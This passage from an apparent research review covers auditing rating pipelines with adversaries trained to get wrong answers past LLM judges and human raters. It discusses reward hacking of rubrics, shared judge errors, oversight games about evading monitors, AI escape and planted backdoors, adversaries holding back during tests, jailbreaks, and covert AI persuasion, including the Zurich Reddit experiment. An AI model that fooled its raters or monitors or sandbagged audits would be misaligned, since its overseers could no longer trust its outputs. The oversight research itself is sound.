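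The system then proposes new criteria and keeps those that separate the two answers. A criterion that rewards must apply only to the honest answer, and one that penalises must apply only to the exploit. In one case about stroke risk, the original rubric allowed an answer to name the right scoring system but miscount the points for an 82-year-old's age, and the repaired rubric included a check on the count.

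Repairing the rubrics reduced the exploit's average lead over the honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer scored higher on only a third of the repaired tasks and reached the 0.20 margin on 22%. After the first repair, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 rubrics during training. Dai and colleagues kept the imperfect rubrics because each was better than the one it replaced and discarding them would have removed nearly four fifths of the repaired tasks.

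The adversary's weights never change, so the share of rubrics it beats can be used to measure progress. The policy's own score would not work because the system could raise it by writing easier tasks. The system uses the adversary's success rate to revise its instructions for writing rubrics. After 17 versions, the instructions included a warning against criteria that an answer can meet by merely mentioning a topic, and a request for specific claims that a judge can check.

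The policy improved as well. The full system scored 0.533 on a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, compared with 0.506 for a version without the adversary. However, LLM judges did all the grading, and the honest answer is only a rough reference because the model that wrote it can be wrong. The researchers sorted 12,147 exploits that arose in training and attributed 14% to a faulty answer key, where the rubric penalised a correct answer or accepted only one of several defensible conventions.

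### Flaws that several judges share

Gibberish that exploits one reward model's quirks doesn't help predict human error. Other exploits also work on judges that the adversary never trained against, which makes it more plausible that they exploit a general weakness.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math. The model wrote answers in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged them without an answer key, and learned to prefer the ones it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to other judges.

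| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 8B | 48% | 57% |

All of them became easier to fool, but the increase was largest within the Qwen family and smallest for Llama.

In a further experiment, the policy earned reward only when judges from all three families accepted its answer. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The false positive rate of a fourth judge, Qwen 14B, which wasn't used in the reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%. Qwen 14B belongs to the same family as one of the three, so the result doesn't show that an unrelated judge would accept wrong answers as often.

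The problem was much smaller when the policy could reason before answering. With the policy at 84% accuracy, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded true accuracy by 9 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. This gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can be largest on problems the policy can seldom solve.

Zhou also found that a judge only told to recompute the answer still had a false positive rate of 72%, but the rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing. Writing the answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it made the smallest judge worse in a programming test.

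A judge repaired this way might be a worse surrogate. Raters in a hurry may not work out the answer for themselves, and a surrogate has to reproduce the mistakes that result. Wen and colleagues' programming reward seems to have partly done this. Debate, which other researchers use to defend LLM judges, has the same problem, because a judge with an opposing critic no longer resembles a rater working alone.

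### What a policy learns from its judge

A judge's error matters more to an audit if the policy can exploit it on new questions. Yue and Vance trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

Judges' mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question. Judges accepted their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones.

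When a judge rejected most answers to one kind of question, the model did learn to refuse other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the 8-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former capitals it had known, although it still answered questions about present-day capitals. In another set of verdicts, the researchers changed only those on the 12 answers, from all accepted to all rejected, and refusals rose from 5% to 90%. The model still gave 94% of the answers correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", so it hadn't forgotten them.

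These errors came from being too strict, whereas an audit looks for bad outputs that win approval. They still suggest how a surrogate could hide a human weakness. If the surrogate is too strict about a whole kind of answer, an adversary may stop writing that kind, even if people would approve it. Judges that rewarded long answers also made the policy's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs, so an adversary should easily find a preference for length that a surrogate shares with people.

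Combining judges didn't solve the problem. On one set of questions, when one of four judges from different companies rejected a right answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. With a majority vote of five judges, the two models still lost 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers, apart from one inconclusive attempt on a different kind of task.

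### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

The reason is the same as for human raters. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse judges that give numerical scores. Suppose each judge's error is c + u, where c is common to all the judges and u is the judge's own. If the parts are independent, the average error of J judges has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

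Suppose judges' scores are averaged, and the error they share and each judge's independent error both have a variance of 0.5. The average then has an error variance of 1 with one judge, 0.625 with four, and 0.505 with a hundred. Adding judges averages out only the independent errors, so a policy can keep exploiting the shared one.

In one of their tests, four judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. If the judges have equal variances, their errors have an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. That happens to match Dooskin's estimate for 15 web design experts.

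Agreement between AI judges can't reveal an error they all share, and the same is true of human raters, so auditors again need an outside measure of quality. If that measure is noisy, the noise looks like an error that all the judges share. Auditors can avoid this by comparing two outside measures whose errors are independent, but the errors of two language models probably aren't.

Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement identified bad answers (its correlation with quality was −0.70), but they had trained the adversary to produce disagreement. Among the starting model's answers, the correlation was only −0.05.

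Using several judges is still worthwhile. When Afrin and Shihab had judges pick the best of many answers to math problems, panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges and overrated their choices less. Combining the scores in more elaborate ways did not clearly lead to better choices than averaging them. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test left little room for any method to do well.

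### Testing a surrogate on people

When AI judges make the same errors, the cause may be similar training data, and human raters won't necessarily make those errors. Auditors can check whether they do by comparing the AI judge or simulated rater with the people it replaces.

Auditors can start by measuring how often the judge agrees with people on ordinary outputs, using the agreement between two human raters as the standard. They should measure agreement on wrong outputs separately. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are correct, and people approve all of those along with 10 of the 20 wrong ones. A judge that makes no mistakes would agree with people on 90% of the outputs but share none of their errors, so it couldn't stand in for them in a search for more wrong outputs that people would approve.

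Next, the auditors train an adversary against the surrogate and give its outputs to raters who took no part in building the surrogate, mixed with correct answers and an ordinary model's mistakes. The result might look like this:

| Source of the wrong answers | Surrogate approves | People approve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 30% | 30% |
| Adversary | 90% | 50% |

The surrogate matched people's approval rate on ordinary mistakes but not on adversarial ones. The adversary raised the surrogate's approval rate by 60 points and people's by 20, so a third of the increase carried over to people. In the game with two squares, the adversary steered 76.4% of choices in simulation and 70% with real people. If 50% is the right baseline, about three quarters of that effect carried over. Some drop is normal even for a good surrogate, because the search favours outputs that the surrogate gets wrong.

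Auditors should report both approval rates along with the drop between them. In the example, the drop is large, but people still approve half of the adversary's wrong answers. A drop from 35% to 32% would be small only because the adversary had found little to exploit.

They then retrain the surrogate on the new human ratings and train a new adversary against it, as Dezfouli and colleagues suggested. If the surrogate had a quirk that people don't share, like feature A in the earlier example, retraining should correct it, and the new adversary could then find feature B.

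These steps cover only outputs the adversary produced. To find errors that people make and the surrogate doesn't, auditors can show raters a sample of wrong answers that the surrogate rejected and count how many the raters approve. They can also check whether the surrogate reproduces known human errors. For example, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in answers with an authoritative tone, so a surrogate for those crowdworkers should also report fewer.

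None of these automated audits included such a test. Bukharin and colleagues came closest, but they had four annotators judge only about 50 pairs for each method and did not retrain on the verdicts. A larger test would be practical. If three raters each spent three minutes per answer on 200 wrong answers from the adversary and 200 from an ordinary model, the work would take 60 hours in total, compared with 1,536 for a single training run. With 200 answers, an approval rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

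## What a passed or failed audit shows

If raters approve a whole class of wrong answers during an audit, the developers learn that their pipeline has a flaw. If the raters reject nearly everything the adversary writes, the developers learn much less, because a better adversary might have succeeded.

### Finding a flaw and failing to find one

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find its failures, can serve as an "existence proof". Likewise, a confirmed exploit proves that a pipeline can fail under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary policy would learn the exploit or whether raters with more time would still be fooled by it.

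*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to weigh both results. Let q₁ be the probability that an audit reports an exploit when the pipeline has a serious weakness, and q₀ the probability that it reports one when the pipeline has none. Finding an exploit multiplies the odds of a serious weakness by q₁/q₀, and finding nothing multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

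Suppose the adversary finds a real weakness 30% of the time when one exists, and the false alarm rate is 1%. Starting from even odds, finding an exploit raises the probability of a weakness to 97%, but a failed search lowers it only to 41%. Auditors can reduce false alarms fairly easily by showing new raters more outputs of the same kind. Finding real weaknesses more often requires a better search, and nobody knows how good the best possible search would be.

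The imbalance can reverse when an audit tests how common a failure is rather than whether it can happen. Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% in a test with 520 trials. Seeing no failures is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. Seeing exactly one is still about 7 times as likely under the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

### How many trials are enough

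Suppose an adversary submits 300 wrong outputs, each to a different rater, and every rater rejects the output. If the adversary's true success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to about 5% when p is 1%. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

The rule of three is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer. After n trials without a success, the upper limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

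The limit applies only to the adversary that wrote the 300 outputs, and a stronger one could exceed it. Even 1% may be too high, since a model that submitted 1,000 harmful changes to a company's code would get about ten through. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

The 300 outputs also came from one training run, so they count as one trial of the search for weaknesses. Kaur makes the same point about a human expert who sends a hundred probes, each informed by the last. To repeat the search, auditors must train a new adversary from scratch. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a weakness, five independent runs will all miss it 17% of the time. Runs that use the same method aren't fully independent, so the real figure is probably higher.

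Ordinary raters seldom reject every wrong answer, so they pass if they approve the adversary's wrong answers no more often than an ordinary model's. If they approve 30% of 200 wrong answers from each source, the difference has a margin of error of 9 percentage points, so the adversary could have raised the approval rate to 39%. Testing repairs to a pipeline that rarely fails takes far more data. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 trials before the repair and as many after it.

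### Ratings from the same people

If ten raters made those 300 judgements, 30 each, the evidence is weaker. If the correlation between one rater's judgements is 0.1, the 300 judgements carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, since 300/(1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 77. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 4%. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly.

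More outputs can't make up for too few raters. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines a test of emotional writing by language models in which three people rated 290 items. Removing one rater could change which model won, and one model's rank ranged from first to last. Reaching the usual standard of reliability would have taken 27 raters, and with three, even 500,000 items would not have been enough. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 in one dataset.

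Repeating an LLM judge's rating adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

### The best of many attempts

The adversary's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. If raters approve 5% of wrong answers, an adversary with 20 independent attempts will get at least one wrong answer approved 64% of the time.

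Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The first jailbreak used the highest-scoring of 392 responses to each request, while the second produced only one response. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent a model requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, it complied at least once with 83% of them. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

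The number of attempts an audit should allow depends on the setting. A coding agent that can resubmit rejected work until someone approves it gets many attempts, while a chatbot whose user reads one answer gets one. Auditors should report both the rate for a single attempt and the number of attempts allowed.

Auditors who select the outputs that fooled the most raters can also mistake chance errors for a weakness in the pipeline. If three raters each independently approve 20% of wrong answers, all three will approve about 8 in every 1,000 by chance. To confirm an exploit, auditors need to test new outputs of the same kind on new raters.

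### Errors in the ground truth

An adversary can exploit a faulty answer key as easily as a faulty rater. Suppose 5% of the answers that the key marks as wrong are actually right, and raters approve 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The measured false positive rate is then 23.5%, close to the true 20%. But training rewards the adversary for answers that raters approve and the key marks as wrong. If right answers grow to 60% of those marked as wrong, the measured rate rises to 62%, even though the raters are as accurate as before.

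To check for this, independent experts can re-examine a random sample of the approved exploits without knowing what the key or the raters decided. Chouldechova and colleagues did something similar with ten supposedly harmful requests about politics, for which another study had reported success rates above 80%, and found that only one clearly broke the relevant policy.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides questions with long worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, that experts have checked. Most of the flawed solutions come with a note on where the error is or what it is.

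| Subject | All samples | Samples that experts marked as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 319 | 222 |
| Graduate-level science | 396 | 382 |
| Problems that apply a theorem | 190 | 190 |
| Python programs | 1,296 | 1,266 |
| Law, surgery and Lojban | 452 | 372 |

Auditors could use the flawed solutions to measure how often raters approve mistakes that no adversary has optimised. They could also ask raters to point to the error, because a rater who rejects an answer for the wrong reason may approve it once the adversary changes the irrelevant feature that made them suspicious.

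The results also show the risk of using one expert as the reference overseer. On the medical questions, which the researchers chose to be difficult, a single clinician identified the recorded error in 34% of flawed solutions, while the best AI model identified it in 80%.

Experts and models wrote some of the flaws in the datasets' solutions on request, so a trained deceiver may make different kinds of errors. The notes also cover only the existing solutions, so someone would have to check any new answers an adversary wrote.

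### Raters who behave differently at work

Raters recruited for an experiment may be more or less careful than working raters. Auditors can send working raters a random sample of the same outputs through their usual software and compare the two groups' approval rates for each kind of error. An overall average could hide a difference, for example if working raters caught more false citations but fewer arithmetic errors.

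Pay and time limits matter for similar reasons. A company that pays raters per judgement encourages them to work fast. If the audit instead pays a bonus for correct verdicts, it encourages more care and may make the pipeline look safer than it is. Auditors should first copy the real working conditions, then vary one of them by random assignment, perhaps giving some raters three minutes and others ten. If the false positive rate hardly differs between the groups, a small mismatch in time limits probably doesn't matter.

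Raters who know someone is trying to fool them may reject more answers. To measure this, auditors can warn a random half of the raters and compare how often each half approves right and wrong answers. Suppose the warning reduces approval of wrong answers from 40% to 20%, but also reduces approval of right answers from 90% to 70%. The warned raters have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

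The share of bad outputs can also affect raters' vigilance. Auditors could show different groups of raters material that is 50%, 10% or 2% bad and see whether the false positive rate rises as bad outputs become rarer. The 2% condition would take a lot of rating time, since 200 bad outputs would require 10,000 outputs in total, or 500 hours at three minutes each.

### Adversaries that are weak, unwilling or badly instructed

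Researchers who attack image classifiers have long faced the difficulty that an attack may fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes this difficulty and proposes testing the attack on a problem known to have a solution.

Auditors can plant a weakness in a rating pipeline and see whether the adversary finds it. For example, they might instruct some raters to approve any answer with a formal citation, without telling the people who train the adversary. *Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* did this in effect, since its simulated overseers had known flaws. Auditors should plant several weaknesses of varying difficulty, because finding an obvious one doesn't show that the adversary could find a subtle one. If the adversary trains against a surrogate, the surrogate must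 have the planted weakness too.

A planted weakness can also expose an adversary that is holding back, unless the adversary detects that it is a test. Kaur notes that if a model behaves differently in the real audit, a failed search is less informative than this control suggests. Auditors can reduce this risk by using adversaries from several developers and training each one directly on the reward.

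Instructions affect what an adversary looks for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. They then gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models, keeping the attack method fixed.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
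|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |

Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't name.

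The figures in the table are less certain. All 45 versions came from five templates, so the apparent effects of examples and definitions may come from other features of the templates. No people took part. Training might also make an adversary less dependent on its instructions, which auditors can check by training adversaries with several sets of instructions and comparing the exploits.

Auditors with a fixed budget also have to choose between many brief searches and a few long ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, compares 50 testers who each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. The first group covers more kinds of attack and the second finds harder ones, so an audit that uses only one approach predictably misses attacks the other would find.

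### Changes after the test

Some differences between an audit and daily use require only recalculating the false positive rate. Suppose raters approve 10% of wrong essays and 40% of wrong programs. An audit with equal numbers of each gives a false positive rate of 25%. If 90% of the wrong outputs in daily use are programs, the expected rate is 37%.

This works only while raters respond to each kind of output as they did in the audit. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention* explains that when those responses change, reweighting old results cannot correct for it. New instructions, a new AI assistant or a few months of practice could each change how raters respond. Auditors can detect such changes by regularly showing raters a fresh sample from a private store of adversarial outputs. That sample may not cover a new model's outputs, which may include kinds that the old adversary never produced.

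### Predicting the oversight of stronger models

It would save work if auditors could predict how a pipeline will cope with the next model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* attempts this for AI overseers, using games between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to evade it. The researchers gave each model an Elo score in each role, fitted so that the Guard's chance of winning is

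1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where H and G are the two scores, so equal scores give 50%.

They then compared these scores with each model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays as well as possible. The slopes varied. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, the models that planted flaws improved faster than those that looked for them.

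| Game | What the Guard must do | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The gap here is the difference in general Elo between the first overseer and the strongest model, and every step in the chain of oversight has to succeed. Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge would score 50% by guessing.

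These figures are extrapolations. The models' general scores spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. The researchers told the models to deceive but did not train them to. In Backdoor Code, stronger models planted more flaws that worked, but the working flaws were no harder to spot. A rising Houdini score therefore doesn't always mean better deception.

Auditors could draw a similar curve for human raters. Suppose raters approve 20%, 26% and 33% of wrong answers from adversaries with general scores of 1100, 1200 and 1300. If the log-odds of approval keep rising linearly with score, as the Elo formula assumes, an adversary at 1700 would get 66% of its wrong answers approved. But with 200 wrong answers from each adversary, the 95% interval for that prediction is about 38% to 86%, even if the trend stays linear.

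A curve this loosely fitted can't replace an audit of the stronger model, though a steep curve would be a reason to audit sooner. Auditors can test the method by fitting the curve without their strongest available model and checking how well it predicts that model's result. Even a good prediction wouldn't rule out a new kind of deception at the next level of capability.

### What an audit report should state

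Published results often leave out basic facts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful results from 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses were harmful. Omissions can also hide faults in an experiment, such as the reward model not being given the story in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

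The table draws on the recommendations of Kaur, Chouldechova and colleagues, and Feffer and colleagues, adapted to human raters. Its entries describe a hypothetical audit.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Pipeline | One rater per answer, ten minutes, no AI assistance, flat pay |
| Model and tasks | The model due for release, on short programming problems |
| Ground truth | Hidden unit tests; experts rechecked 50 approved errors and upheld 48 |
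| Adversary | Starting model, reward, full instructions, what it could see, five training runs |
| Planted weaknesses | The adversary found four of five |
| Raters | 200 working raters, not warned; each judged two wrong and two right answers |
| Attempts | One per problem, with no selection of the best |
| Smallest rise the audit could reliably detect, set in advance | 13 percentage points |
| Wrong answers approved | 58 of 200 from the adversary, 52 of 200 from an ordinary model |
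| Right answers approved | 360 of 400 |
| Difference in false positive rate | 3 points, with a 95% interval from −6 to 12 |
| Strongest claim the result supports | This adversary did not raise the false positive rate by more than about 12 points |
| When to repeat the audit | After any change to the model, tasks, instructions or group of raters |

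## The ethics of trying to deceive raters

An audit is most realistic when raters don't know which outputs come from the adversary, or even that there is one. This secrecy conflicts with research ethics, because people should know what a study involves before they agree to join it.

Auditors have to hide which answers are adversarial, but they can tell raters beforehand that some are, which reduces the conflict between deceiving raters and getting their informed consent. A consent form could say, "We wrote some of these answers to mislead you, and will tell you which ones at the end." This warning may make raters more suspicious than they would be at work, but auditors can measure that effect.

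### Agreeing to be misled

US research rules allow this kind of general consent. They exempt brief, harmless studies of adults from full ethics review, but a study that misleads participants about its nature or purpose is exempt only if they agree beforehand to be misled (rule quoted in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*). *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, justifies this on the grounds that the risk is low and the advance agreement respects people's autonomy. The exemption might cover an hour of grading math solutions, but probably not weeks of viewing disturbing material.

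Brown University advises researchers to tell participants that some parts of the study will not be explained until it ends. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) adds that researchers may use deception only if its scientific value justifies it and no honest method would work, and that they may not deceive participants about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. That last condition is hard for an audit to meet, because someone might happily read false math solutions but refuse to be a target for personal flattery or bad medical advice. The consent form should therefore name the topics and the kinds of tactic.

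Ethics committees can sometimes waive consent altogether. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists the US conditions, one of which is that the research "could not practicably be carried out" without a waiver. Most audits would fail that condition, because getting general consent from raters is practicable.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) suggests that people can consent to a covert test in general terms without the test becoming obvious to them. Its 3,160 participants were told that they might encounter persuasive information and were given an AI assistant to use. For some, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation allowed it. When asked after eight weeks whether the assistant had tried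 to persuade them, these participants gave ratings only 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than a control group did.

People could still be persuaded after the consent form warned them. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations in the same study. The covert arguments moved them by only 0.034, but 40% of the people assigned to receive them never encountered one. Everyone received the same warning, so the experiment can't show how much larger the effects would have been without it.

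### Debriefing, withdrawal and pay

The American Psychological Association's standards, reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, require researchers to explain a deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and to let participants withdraw their data. Auditors can therefore wait to explain the deception until the last rater has finished, so that early raters don't warn later ones.

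A good debriefing can undo false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a model argued for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about and raised their belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then revealed the deception and used a second AI conversation to rebut the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

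That measurement came straight after the correction, so it doesn't show how long the repair lasts. Persuasion can last when it isn't corrected. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained a month later. Raters should therefore learn what was wrong with each answer they approved, and not just that some answers were false. Quiz takers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* received a similar correction when they were given the correct answers afterwards. However, raters who have learned an exploit can no longer serve as fresh subjects in the next round.

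Letting raters withdraw their data can distort the results, because those who were fooled may be more likely to withdraw. Suppose 200 raters each judge one wrong answer and 100 approve it. If 20 of the fooled raters and 5 of the others withdraw, the measured false positive rate falls from 50% to 46%. Auditors can report the number of withdrawals so that readers can calculate the range of possible true rates, which here runs from 40% (if none of the 25 had approved) to 52.5% (if all of them had).

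When raters earn bonuses for accuracy, an adversary that deceives them can lower their pay. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, which cut their average pay from about $2.36 to $2.12 per question. Auditors could keep the bonus but pay it in full for every adversarial answer, whatever the rater decided. They can announce this in advance, because raters who can't tell which answers are adversarial still have a reason to check them all.

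### Research subject or employee

Whether a rater gets these protections may depend on who runs the test and why. The US regulations in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* cover research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so a company that funds a test of its own raters may fall outside them. The regulations also define research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The same test might therefore be research if the company plans to publish and quality control if it doesn't, even though the rater's experience is identical.

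A research subject can refuse, leave without penalty and complain to an independent committee. An employee has the protection of labour law and a contract, but usually can't refuse to have their work checked, and developers already check raters by slipping known-answer questions into their work. Freelancers on a crowd-work site may have neither an ethics committee nor an employment contract.

Even research studies sometimes go without review by an ethics committee. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion (2026)* had no such review, on the grounds that it only collected questionnaires and involved no intervention. Its participants gave consent and received a full debriefing, but these protections depended on the researchers' own judgement.

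The line matters most when a manager wants to see individual results. An adversary is trained to fool competent people, so a rater who approves its answers may be no worse than their colleagues. Suppose 200 equally skilled raters each judge five adversarial answers, and each answer has an even chance of fooling them. About six raters will approve all five by chance. If the manager disciplines those six, who are no less skilled than the rest, the other raters will learn to reject anything doubtful, including good answers.

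The company should promise in writing that managers will see only totals, and it should store raters' names separately from their verdicts. Someone other than the rater's manager should ask for consent, and raters who decline should get ordinary work at the same pay, because otherwise those who depend on the job have little real freedom to refuse.

### Distressing material and vulnerable people

Sen and colleagues compare research that exposes people to misinformation with medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Doctors in those trials use the lowest dose needed to answer the question. Auditors can likewise pick the most harmless subject where raters make the same error. If they want to know whether raters trust citations they haven't checked, false citations about medieval trade will work as well as false citations about cancer drugs.

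Even a little exposure to false claims can affect what people believe. Sen and colleagues cite an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which answering survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey offered a true explanation beside each theory.

An audit on a harmless topic such as medieval trade reveals little about pipelines built to judge disturbing content. The psychologists' standards forbid deceiving people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress, so auditors should describe the material beforehand and let raters skip it. Velez and colleagues also built a system that immediately alerted them to sensitive or unsafe conversations.

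Recruiting vulnerable people for an audit exposes those most likely to be hurt, but excluding them hides the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found in simulation. It is better to start with simulated users, and a result from healthy volunteers should not count as evidence that vulnerable users are safe.

Auditors also have a duty to people outside the study. If raters approve a false answer in a live pipeline, it could enter the training data of a real product, so auditors have to keep adversarial outputs and their ratings out of that data.

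### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without their consent. They used AI accounts to argue with users of r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured persuasion by counting how often users marked a comment as having changed their view.

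The researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. The moderators told users on April 26, 2025, in a post archived in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025). The post quotes the researchers' defence that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

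Those checks let through accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another model guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts for use in the replies. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

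The researchers cited an approval number from the university. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the faculty's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. According to the moderators, the researchers switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again.

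Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen," as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Others worried that forum users would no longer trust that they were talking to people. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said that people who take part in research provide a service and must hear about even low risks. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also criticized the method, pointing out that the researchers did not control for bots or trolls among the users they were persuading.

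The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but at first it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. A draft had already circulated, and Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI's comments.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of those comments. The system had written 16 candidate replies to each post and used an AI judge to choose the best one, much as Khan and colleagues did with their debaters. In 42.9% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, which it could not have had. It cited outside sources in 74.8% and disagreed with or corrected the user in 93.3%, often after conceding a point.

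Earlier studies of the forum found that most human replies make no claim to authority. The comparison with the new study is rough, because those replies came from different threads and a language model did the new study's labelling. Jaidka and Ahmed also didn't test which tactics changed people's minds.

### What a consented audit would change

| Objection to the Reddit experiment | Does it apply to a consented audit? |
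|---|---|
| Nobody agreed to take part | No |
| A model profiled people from their past posts | Only if the audit tests targeted manipulation |
| The AI invented traumatic experiences | Only if auditors allow it to |
| The experiment damaged trust in a community | Partly, since raters may come to distrust their employer |
| The method changed after the ethics review | Yes |
| People came away with false beliefs | Yes, until the debriefing |

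The change of method is a bigger problem for an audit than it was in Zurich. A policy's tactics change during training, and the audit is meant to find tactics that nobody predicted, so a committee can't approve them all in advance. It can instead approve limits, such as no invented victims and no use of personal data. Someone outside the research team should then check the outputs before raters see them, because the Zurich researchers' own checks were not enough.

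### An adversary in the wrong hands

A model that has learned to get false answers past careful raters could also help a fraudster. Persuasion training can make a small model that runs on a laptop about as persuasive as a much larger one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

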